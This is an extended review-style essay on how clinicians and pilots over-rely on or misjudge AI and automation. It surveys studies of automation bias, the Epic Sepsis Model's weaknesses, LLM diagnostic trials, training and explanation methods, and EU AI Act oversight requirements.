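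An eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service provides better evidence about checking. The readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time, so they probably overlooked some of the cancers rather than seeing them and deferring to the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

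A belief about the AI can itself lead readers to look less. A reader who thinks the AI marks every cancer has little reason to search an unmarked area. To separate the two explanations, researchers could warn half the readers about a type of cancer the system tends to miss, then see whether those readers search for it more carefully than the others.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When a radiologist and an AI agree, the radiologist has to decide how strongly their agreement supports the conclusion. This depends on whether the two opinions are independent, meaning that one adds evidence the other doesn't already reflect.

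Suppose 10% of patients like the one a radiologist is examining have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by four. The AI then reports a finding that, on its own, would also multiply them by four.

| Evidence | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither finding | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The radiologist's finding | 4 to 9 | 31% |
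| Both findings, if they are independent | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Both findings, if the AI has only detected the same shadow | 4 to 9 | 31% |

If the AI has only detected the same shadow, its report adds nothing, and a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will think pneumonia more than twice as likely as it is. Most real cases fall between these extremes, because two readers of one image notice some of the same features and some different ones. Steyvers and Kumar describe research showing that if a person and an AI make different enough errors, combining their predictions can improve accuracy even when one is clearly better than the other.

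Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists combine their own opinions with an AI's. The 227 participants estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI, a predictive model first described in 2019, used only the X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

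Even so, the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the average gap between their estimates and the correct answer by about 4%. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if five chest specialists' probability estimates averaged above 50%. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and fell when it gave an intermediate one.

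More information should not make a person less accurate on average if they combine it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists might have combined the evidence. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading but gave it too little weight. An AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds by four multiplied them by only about 1.4.

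In the pneumonia example, that would raise the radiologist's estimate from 31% to about 39%. This is too high if the AI has only repeated her finding and far too low if its finding is independent. Telling her to trust the AI more would help if its finding is independent but make her less accurate if it has only repeated hers.

Treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the AI, looking at the same X-ray, gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, it can look like extra support. If she gave it full weight as independent evidence, her estimate would rise to 79%. But if the AI usually gives a higher score when a shadow like this one is pneumonia, 30% is a reason for doubt. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates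 on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

A mistaken mental model is one possible cause, but Agarwal and colleagues leave the question open. They had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, shown them 50 examples of its output and required them to pass a comprehension test. The radiologists may have known that they and the AI were using the same evidence without considering how this should affect their estimates. Similarly, some of the 737 pilots knew about the autothrottle but didn't use that knowledge when they needed it.

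Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. They measured accuracy as agreement with five specialists, who can be wrong, but the main results held under other definitions of the correct answer. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would gain.

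A realistic view of one's own accuracy can also become outdated. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the drop doesn't prove that using AI eroded anyone's skill. But if it did, an endoscopist who still judged herself by her earlier performance would overestimate her ability to catch what the AI missed.

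### When a score repeats a clinician's suspicion

An AI's output can also depend on the clinician's own opinion. A possible example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a predictive model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

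These percentages appear to measure how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model was of little use before a clinician ordered the test.

Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion instead of the patient's physiology. The figures alone don't prove this, because patients are often less ill before anyone orders a culture, so even a model that used only vital signs would probably do worse at that stage. Either way, clinicians would need to know that the model was least informative before a culture was ordered, when they most needed an early warning.

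Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, and the patient's risk score then rises. If the score rose because of the order, it reflects the doctor's own suspicion and adds no independent evidence, though it may look like a second opinion. A low score can also mislead her, because it may mean only that nobody has suspected sepsis yet. For this reason, the emergency physician who expected a call from Sepsis Watch after ordering blood cultures had noticed a pattern worth investigating.

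Sánchez reports a separate evaluation of the Epic model covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. According to Mirugwe, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians who had learned to doubt this model may have understood it better than anyone who relied on its headline figure of 87%, so ignoring an alert was not necessarily under-reliance. They could still have missed patients for whom the alert was right.

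### Physicians and large language models

Doctors can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the image. An LLM's diagnosis is harder to check. Sánchez argues that checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis independently.

This may help explain why physicians gained so little from GPT-4 in the 2024 trial that Lin cites. Fifty physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine answered complex written cases with their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The uncertainty range for GPT-4's effect on the physicians' scores ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

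The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Dismissing correct suggestions would be under-reliance, the opposite of what the mammogram experiment found. The trial did not test these explanations, so it can't show that mistaken beliefs about LLMs were responsible.

A more recent study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), found signs of both benefit and over-reliance. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the physicians had no outside help. They could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation.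 After statistical adjustment, the list included the right diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, but the physicians couldn't see its suggestions. This let the researchers estimate how often physicians would have made the same mistake as the AI anyway.

| AI's leading suggestion | Physician's first diagnosis matched it when displayed | Physician's first diagnosis matched it when hidden |
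| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Showing physicians a wrong suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 16 percentage points, which suggests over-reliance, but the increase was not statistically significant. Showing them a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, so wrong suggestions seem to have persuaded them almost as easily as right ones. The physicians could still benefit overall because the AI was right more often than wrong. With so few cases, however, the true effects of right and wrong suggestions could be quite different.

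When the AI's suggestion was wrong but hidden from physicians, they still made the same mistake 40% of the time. A physician who reaches a diagnosis alone and then finds that the AI agrees should therefore be less reassured than if the AI's errors were independent of the physician's.

The assistant appeared to help most with difficult cases and to lower accuracy slightly on the easiest ones. This pattern may be partly due to how the researchers classified the cases. They counted a case as easy if unassisted physicians had done well on it, but some of those physicians will have been lucky, which makes the assisted group look worse by comparison. The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' listed affiliations. Unlike in the 2024 trial, the unassisted physicians could not use even ordinary reference sources.

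The LLMs in these two studies, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came out in 2023 and 2024, and current models are much stronger. If a newer model is right more often, dismissing its advice will more often be a mistake, but its rarer errors may be harder to catch. Neither study measured how physicians work with such a model.

Evidence on better ways of working with LLMs is growing. Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, found only the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. They also cite newer studies suggesting that gains may depend on training or on a structured way of working. If the clinician and the AI assess each case separately, as in the follow-up trial that Lin describes, the AI can't influence the clinician's first opinion, but both can still make the same mistake.

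### Whether understanding a system helps people catch its mistakes

If mistaken beliefs lead to poor oversight, teaching people how a system works should improve their oversight. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools and were not professionals in safety-critical work. Each wrote a job application letter with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older LLM. The researchers arranged for two of every five suggestions to contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

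Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, and they later answered more questions about its workings correctly. This second group accepted more faulty suggestions per word they wrote, though the researchers had expected them to accept fewer, and their finished letters contained more errors.

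Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much. The group that learned this rated the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People in both groups noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so the extra errors can't simply mean that one group thought the assistant was perfect.

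The result needs confirmation. The comparison of faulty suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot study with eight people had found the opposite. There, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned how the assistant worked were faulty, compared with 22% for the others. The main study also had a smaller share of native English speakers in the group that watched the longer video (42%, compared with 67%), though further analysis found no sign that this explained the result.

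The longer video may also have taught the wrong things for this task. It explained that the system filtered suggestions before displaying them, which could easily sound like a quality check, but the filter removed duplicates and blocked content, not mistakes. The program also spoiled suggestions at random, so knowing how the LLM worked could not have helped anyone predict which ones to check.

Knowing where a system fails seems more useful. Drivers who had read about the limits of adaptive cruise control paid more attention to the road in situations where the system might fail. Players who worked with the AI system Marvin could earn money by learning which objects it misjudged. The drivers and players weren't professionals, and adaptive cruise control is conventional automation rather than machine learning. But the results suggest that telling a nurse what a sepsis model leaves out would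 help her more than teaching her how training sets its weights.

### Whether "complacency" is a folk theory

Researchers often explain people's failure to check automation as complacency. On this view, people become too satisfied with reliable automation and stop monitoring it properly. The idea comes largely from research on conventional automation in aviation.

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that complacency is itself a folk model, which means much the same as a folk theory. They objected that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that it is impossible to disprove, and that it is too easy to apply to situations it was never meant to explain. They wanted researchers to rely less on uncertain states of mind and study how people perform.

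Their first two objections are easy to see in an accident investigation. An investigator may conclude that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. No observation could prove this explanation wrong, and an airline can't use it to decide what to change.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending three related ideas that critics had also called folk models: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments supported these ideas, and that researchers could measure them separately from task performance, through behaviour, physical signs and people's own reports.

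Complacency can pass the same test if researchers measure checking separately from its result and set a standard for how much checking is enough. Suppose a nurse would have to spend more than 33 hours reviewing 1,000 low sepsis scores, at two minutes each, to find one missed case. If she doesn't review them and a patient is harmed, calling her complacent assumes that those hours would not have done more good elsewhere.

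The mammogram experiment recorded how often radiologists erred when the system's suggestion was wrong. "Automation bias" is a fair name for that pattern, but it doesn't explain whether the radiologists trusted the system too much, doubted themselves or stopped looking carefully. The eye-tracking study comes closer to meeting Dekker and Hollnagel's demand, because it recorded where readers looked as well as which cancers they missed.

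## What has been shown to correct mistaken beliefs

A hospital that wants its nurses to catch a sepsis model's mistakes can teach them about the model and then check four things: whether a nurse knows that the model doesn't use admission notes, whether she predicts that it will miss a patient whose only early sign is in a note, whether she calls a doctor about that patient despite a low score, and whether she would still do so a year later.

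Researchers have tried to correct mistaken beliefs about machine learning with general courses on AI, lessons on a particular system, practice with a system's failures, and explanations shown next to its output. They have rarely measured more than one or two outcomes at once, so it is often unclear why a method worked or failed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes to an AI system as well as their decisions about its advice and their performance.

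### What general courses teach

A general course on AI tries to replace false ideas with correct ones that apply to many systems. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 evaluations of such training, mostly for doctors and medical students. Two-thirds of the programmes taught an introduction to AI. The programmes improved knowledge, skills and attitudes, and some changed what people did at work. None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and none measured a benefit to patients. The review covers research up to August 2024, so it misses most of the work on LLMs.

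Many of the evaluations compared surveys from before and after the course. If the least interested people drop out, the average score can rise even if nobody has learned anything. Only 28 of the 93 learners on a 12-week online course in Germany completed it.

*Empowering nursing students during AI era* describes a ten-session course for 1,000 nursing students in Egypt. A month after the course ended, their average score on a knowledge scale had risen from 15.0 to 30.3 out of 32. The study had no control group, but the students are unlikely to have doubled their scores without the course.

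The students' acceptance of AI also rose, from 67 to 122 out of 136. This is harder to interpret because whether it is an improvement depends on how reliable the systems they later work with are. The published results don't show whether the students could tell a reliable system from an unreliable one, such as the Epic Sepsis Model.

Other courses have relied on students to judge their own progress. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, the average self-rating of 139 students rose from 3.57 to 4.23, again with no control group. Pilots' ratings of their own understanding were a poor indicator of what they could explain, so this result is weak evidence of what the students learned.

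*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a controlled experiment, though on persuasion rather than safety-critical work. People who played the part of an LLM in training scored higher than the control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), and gained most in their understanding of data. But they rated their ability to recognise persuasion by AI only slightly higher (5.53 against 5.42), and the difference was not statistically significant.

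### Redesigning a course on the A320

Teaching people about a specific system can correct the mistakes they make with it. The most detailed example involves airline pilots and conventional automation. Researchers who studied pilots as they moved to the Airbus A320 found that managed descent confused the pilots most, and looked for the cause in their training.

One pilot had trouble with something the course had failed to explain. He was too high and selected a higher speed to get down sooner. In other aircraft, the autopilot would have lowered the nose to gain speed, and he would have descended faster. In a managed descent, the autopilot keeps the nose on the planned path, so the engines sped up instead. The aircraft came down no faster, and he could not see why.

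The researchers went through the handbook, the computer-based lessons and the other materials line by line and listed every concept. Together the materials were fairly complete, but each left things out, and the concepts came in an order that made them hard to connect. The computer-based lesson on managed descent was the worst. Its third slide described an approach to Cairo of a kind that these pilots, who flew within the United States, would almost never make. The fourth showed an aircraft that had already flown past the point where it should have started down, an exception that pilots saw before they had been taught how a normal descent works.

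The new lesson began with the descent path, because everything else depends on it. Before the descent, the computer plans an idle section down to the first altitude limit and then a series of straight sections between the later limits. The lesson next explained how the aircraft follows the path, and then what happens when it leaves the path. Each step repeated the earlier ideas and showed what the pilot would see on the displays. The explanations also used ideas pilots already relied on, such as raising the nose to slow down.

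The researchers hoped that the new lesson would reduce automation surprises. The case for it rests on how well it fits the pilots' known difficulties, not on a comparison of pilots who took the old and new versions. The case is still plausible, because Mauro and colleagues found no measurable difference in how well pilots explained automation based on where they had learned about it, as one would expect if the sources shared the same gaps.

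The method would only partly transfer to machine learning. A hospital could list every concept in its training on a sepsis model and check whether the course explains the model's inputs before its alerts. But the A320 researchers could find out exactly how managed descent works, and nobody can describe a sepsis model's behaviour as completely.

### What pathologists want to know before using an AI

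Someone designing a course on a predictive model has to choose which facts to include. To find out what prospective users wanted to know, Cai, Winter and colleagues (*Hello AI*, 2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer.

Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do well, and what the pathologists called its point of view. They compared this to knowing a colleague. One pathologist may grade borderline tumours more severely than another, so a doctor who asks for a second opinion needs to know how severely that colleague tends to grade. An AI trained on a severe grader's decisions will tend to grade severely too.

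Treating AI like a colleague leads to a good question here, although the same comparison misled some of the pilots who imagined an AI co-pilot. The study shows what pathologists thought would help them, but it did not test whether the information made them more accurate.

In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe how they wrote training materials for an AI assistant that helps pathologists grade prostate cancer. They report that the materials affected the strategies pathologists used with the assistant in a trial deployment. Writing the materials also gave the team a better understanding of what pathologists needed, which led it to change how it developed and assessed the model. Engineers who have to explain a system to its users may discover that their own idea of the job is wrong. Leveson's scheme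 allows for this kind of mistake, but most training does not address it.

### Choosing examples that show where an AI fails

A list of a model's strengths and limits can be too long to remember or too vague to apply. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses a few example cases to teach instead.

The algorithm for choosing training examples is based on the assumption that people compare each new case with the examples they remember. If one is similar enough, they do what was right for that example. Otherwise they rely on what they believed before the training. The algorithm estimates how many mistakes a person would avoid by learning from each possible example and keeps the one that would prevent the most. It then recalculates and chooses the next one.

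Suppose a radiologist accepts everything that an AI reports. In 1,000 scans, she could have avoided 40 of its mistakes on patients with metal implants, 15 on children and 8 on blurred images. The algorithm picks an implant case as her first lesson because it would prevent the most mistakes. If 10 of the 15 mistakes on children involved implants, that lesson already covers them. A child's scan would then prevent only 5 more mistakes and a blurred image would prevent 8, so the algorithm picks a blurred image next.

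The algorithm also has to decide how widely each lesson applies. If the radiologist learns to distrust the AI only for one type of pacemaker, she will miss most of the AI's mistakes, but if she learns to distrust it for every chest scan, she will reject good advice. The algorithm can therefore require that the same action, either relying on the AI or not, be right for nearly all the cases a lesson covers.

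Choosing examples one at a time may not produce the best possible set. But if every lesson is right for all the cases it covers, the chosen examples achieve at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of the same size would. For example, if people make 100 mistakes without training and the best nine examples would cut this to 40, the algorithm's nine will cut it to 62 or fewer.

That guarantee depends on people learning as the algorithm assumes. In a computer simulation that made this assumption, four examples raised accuracy on an image-recognition task from 91.0% to 96.3%.

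Real people were harder to teach. Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 online workers, not professionals, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages with the help of a simulated AI. The questions covered 11 topics, including music and soccer, and the AI was either always right or always wrong on each topic. The 50 people who received the new training each worked through nine examples. After answering, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then two contrasting examples and some typical words from the topic. They then wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI.

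Only 25 of the 50 people wrote accurate rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians, or rules that had nothing to do with the pattern. After a simpler form of training, which highlighted important words in each example, 14 of 50 people wrote accurate rules.

| Group | Average score on the test |
| --- | --- |
| New training, accurate rules | 62.8 |
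| New training, inaccurate rules | 53.5 |
| New training, everyone | 58.2 |
| Simpler training, everyone | 52.9 |
| No training, but could see the AI's answers | 57.6 |

The scores measure how closely people's answers matched the correct ones. Overall, people who had the new training scored no better than people who had none. But the comparison favored the untrained group, who could look at each of the AI's answers before deciding whether to use it, while the trained group had to decide without seeing them.

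People who wrote accurate rules scored about nine points higher than those who did not. Learning where the AI failed may explain the difference, but careful readers would probably have written better rules and answered more questions correctly anyway. Even the people who wrote accurate rules did not always follow them. The AI's errors depended only on the topic, which made them much more regular than a real model's. If half the participants could not describe that pattern, a clinician may struggle to learn a less regular one from nine cases.

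### From predicting errors to better decisions

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment in which researchers produced the rules for people. They first recorded how people performed with and without a real AI system. Their algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and an LLM described each group in words.

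The LLM's first description was often too broad. For a group of pictures of empty highways at night, it mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of traffic. The algorithm then searched for pictures that fitted the description but weren't in the group, such as a busy city street at night, and gave them to the LLM as counterexamples. After two rounds, the LLM described the group as clear, uncongested highways at night.

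Before the lessons, participants received a card of basic facts about the AI, an idea that came partly from the work with pathologists. This is the card for a system that looks for traffic lights in blurred pictures.

| Topic | Entry on the card |
| --- | --- |
| Input | A blurred image |
| Output | Whether there is a traffic light, a box around it and a confidence score |
| Training data | Road images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area |
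| Aim of training | Detecting traffic lights and other objects |
| Average accuracy | 78% for the AI, 72% for people |
| AI's accuracy by type of image | 90% with more than five traffic lights, 62% with one to four, 86% with none |

On a similar card for a sepsis model, the line on inputs would correct a nurse who thinks the model reads admission notes. Separate figures for each type of case are just as useful, because an average of 78% doesn't show that this system often fails when there are only a few lights.

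In each lesson, participants judged a picture, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read the rule for pictures like it. They later repeated the lessons they had got wrong. This training raised their accuracy with the AI by 5.2% compared with no training. The participants were again online workers, but the AI was a real predictive model, and nobody had designed its errors to be easy to learn.

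The method had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an older LLM. Showing people advice about when to rely on the LLM, without the lessons, made them less accurate. Mozannar and colleagues did not establish why the results differed between the two tasks. People may find it easier to see whether a picture shows a crowded street than to recognize what makes an exam question hard for an LLM. If so, this kind of teaching may work better for medical images than for written diagnoses.

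### Trained physicians and faulty advice

Two randomised trials in Pakistan tested physicians who had taken a course on LLMs. Both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and gave the physicians 75 minutes for up to six written cases.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* found a large benefit from access to the LLM. The physicians' training course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes, according to LUMS, a university in Lahore where some of the researchers work. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), had set a minimum of ten hours.

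*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the second trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The physicians in this trial had also completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The researchers then inserted errors into some of the LLM's recommendations.

| | Trial of access to GPT-4o | Trial of faulty advice |
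| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians who completed it | 58 | 44 |
| What the control group received | Usual reference sources | Usual sources and GPT-4o's advice without errors |
| What the other group received | The same sources and GPT-4o | The same, but with errors in the advice on three of six cases |
| Control group's average score | 42.6% | 84.9% |
| Other group's average score | 71.4% | 73.3% |
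| Adjusted difference | 27.5 points higher | 14.0 points lower |

The errors affected only half of the cases, so if they caused the whole difference, physicians lost about 28 points on each affected case. Physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, down from 90.5%. Using the LLM was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted it.

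Every physician in the trial had taken the AI-literacy training, so without an untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the training failed. The trained physicians lost 14 points, but untrained physicians might have lost the same amount, or 25. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes the training as not having eliminated automation bias, which is more careful than saying it failed.

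The Pakistani trial of access to an LLM can't show that training made the LLM useful. Trained physicians in that trial scored 27.5 points higher with the LLM than without it, while physicians without such training gained only two points from GPT-4 in a 2024 American trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. But the control group scored 74% in the American trial and 42.6% in the Pakistani one, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve. The trials also used different models, and GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it.

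A trial could settle the matter by assigning some physicians to the course and others to a waiting list, then giving both groups the same mix of good and faulty advice. The experiment with the job-letter assistant had roughly this design. The training seemed to backfire, but it was very short and the participants were not professionals.

### Why knowing that AI errs is not enough

Some clinicians lack basic facts about AI. In a 2023 trial reported by Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the clinicians did not know that a model could be systematically biased. A general course can easily correct that, but it can't show a physician which of a model's answers are wrong.

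A physician can catch more of an LLM's mistakes if she knows where they tend to occur, even if she has no more time and doubts the LLM no more than before. Suppose an LLM is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and she has time to recheck 20 of them thoroughly. If she knows only the error rate, she has to choose the 20 at random and will catch about two mistakes. If she also knows that six of the ten mistakes concern drug side effects, which come up in 15 cases, she can recheck those 15 and catch all six.

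Telling people to doubt a system does little to protect them from its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Errors in an LLM's answers may be especially hard to spot because its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones, although Sánchez notes that the studies in his review did not test this directly.

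### Practice with failures

Another way to teach people what an error looks like is to let them experience some. They commit to an answer, find out immediately whether they and the system were right, and try again. The lessons about traffic lights worked this way and are the best evidence that this method can improve decisions. Among the drivers who tried adaptive cruise control, those who had not read about a failure did not become more attentive in situations where it could occur until they had experienced one.

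People seldom get practice at recognising failures through ordinary use, because they can use a reliable system hundreds of times without seeing it fail. An instructor who wants to teach this skill has to include failures in the training.

A practice session with five failures in 20 cases makes failures 250 times as common as they are in a system that fails once in 1,000 uses. People may learn to recognise a failure but also conclude that the system is hopeless. The instructor can reduce this risk by telling them the true failure rate and by including cases that look suspicious but are correct.

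A randomised trial with 45 first-year ultrasound residents in China came close to testing this kind of practice. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* compared three groups. One studied with textbooks and medical websites, another used only ChatGPT-4o, and the third used ChatGPT-4o and met an experienced physician for an hour a week to evaluate and correct the model's answers. The weekly meeting replaced an hour of private study, so the third group had no extra time, but it still did best.

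The trial was about learning ultrasonography, so it does not show that the residents became better at catching an AI's mistakes. They also spent an hour a week with an expert, and discussing a textbook in that hour might have helped them as much. A stronger test would give every group the same teacher and vary only whether the AI's answers in the sessions contained errors.

Medical schools have begun to combine teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a trial exercise in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. None of this evidence comes from pilots, which is surprising because airlines already use simulators to rehearse failures too rare or dangerous to practise in the air. They could also simulate a runway camera that fails in snow.

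### Explanations shown with the output

A system can also show people reasons for each answer as they work. In theory, this lets a user see when the system has relied on something irrelevant. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. A box around a suspicious spot on a scan can do this, because a radiologist can look at the spot in seconds. Three paragraphs of reasoning about a diagnosis may take longer to check than making the diagnosis would.

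Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested explanations from a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician each assessed 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimates, and finally with its explanations as well. The explanations matched parts of the image to parts of images from the training data, so that a clinician could see, for example, that the fetus resembled a certain 30-week fetus.

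| Stage | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimates helped the clinicians a great deal. Adding explanations improved their performance further, but the improvement was not statistically significant and could have come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations last. The clinicians would have done better still by copying the model, but they were not used to estimating age by eye because they normally take measurements.

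Individual clinicians' reactions differed widely from the average. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model's estimates rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate when they saw explanations, and those who found them helpful tended to improve. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

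Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often clinicians relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. This rate rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose slightly, while trust in the model did not change significantly. Some clinicians found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model judged images differently than they did. Those who noticed this difference may have been right about the model, even though it made them like it less.

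At the start, the clinicians rated their comfort with using such a model in their own practice at an average of 4.30 out of 5. By the end, the average had fallen to 3.50 (p = 0.046). This result needs confirmation because the study had only ten participants and many questions, and the p-value is close to the threshold for statistical significance. The researchers compared comfort only before and after the whole study, so the fall may have had little to do with the explanations.

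Larger studies suggest that explanations do little to protect people from a faulty system's errors. In the trial that Healthcare Dive reported, a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that when an LLM gave a biased answer, showing physicians its reasoning did not reduce the harm to their own answers.

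Citations can make an LLM's advice more persuasive even when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without an LLM, and its help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to the LLM's right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When physicians were right and the LLM was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% of the time with one.

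Citations could still be worth having. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the LLM is right and the physician wrong in 20, and the physician is right and the LLM wrong in five. At the reported rates, adding citations would raise the number of mistakes corrected from about seven to 15, and the number of physicians misled from fewer than one to about three. Physicians would be more accurate overall but much worse at catching the LLM's errors. The answers with citations may also have differed in other ways that made them more convincing, so these figures probably don't measure the effect of citations alone.

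### How long the effects last

Very little evidence shows whether any of these corrections last. The nursing students took their second test a month after the course. Many of the evaluations that Woods and colleagues reviewed tested people only at the end, and the trials with faulty LLM advice and traffic lights did not report a later test.

Experience may soon outweigh what people learn in training. Mozannar and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling people a model's accuracy affected their trust in it, but the effect quickly diminished once they had seen the model at work. Relying on experience is reasonable if it is a fair sample of how the model performs. But if the model rarely fails, people can go a month without seeing a failure and come to disregard a true warning, as drivers forgot the real limits of adaptive cruise control.

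Updating the model can also make training out of date, even if people remember it well. A card of basic facts is easy to revise if the developer tests the new version on the same types of case. New lessons take more work, because the method used for the traffic lights requires new records of how people perform with the updated model.

### What European law requires

Employers in the European Union have legal as well as practical reasons to train people who work with AI. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, taking into account what people already knew and the setting in which they would use the system. The Act set no minimum hours or test, and did not require evidence that the training works. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself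 and national governments to encourage such training, again without requiring evidence that it works.

The Act is more specific about high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

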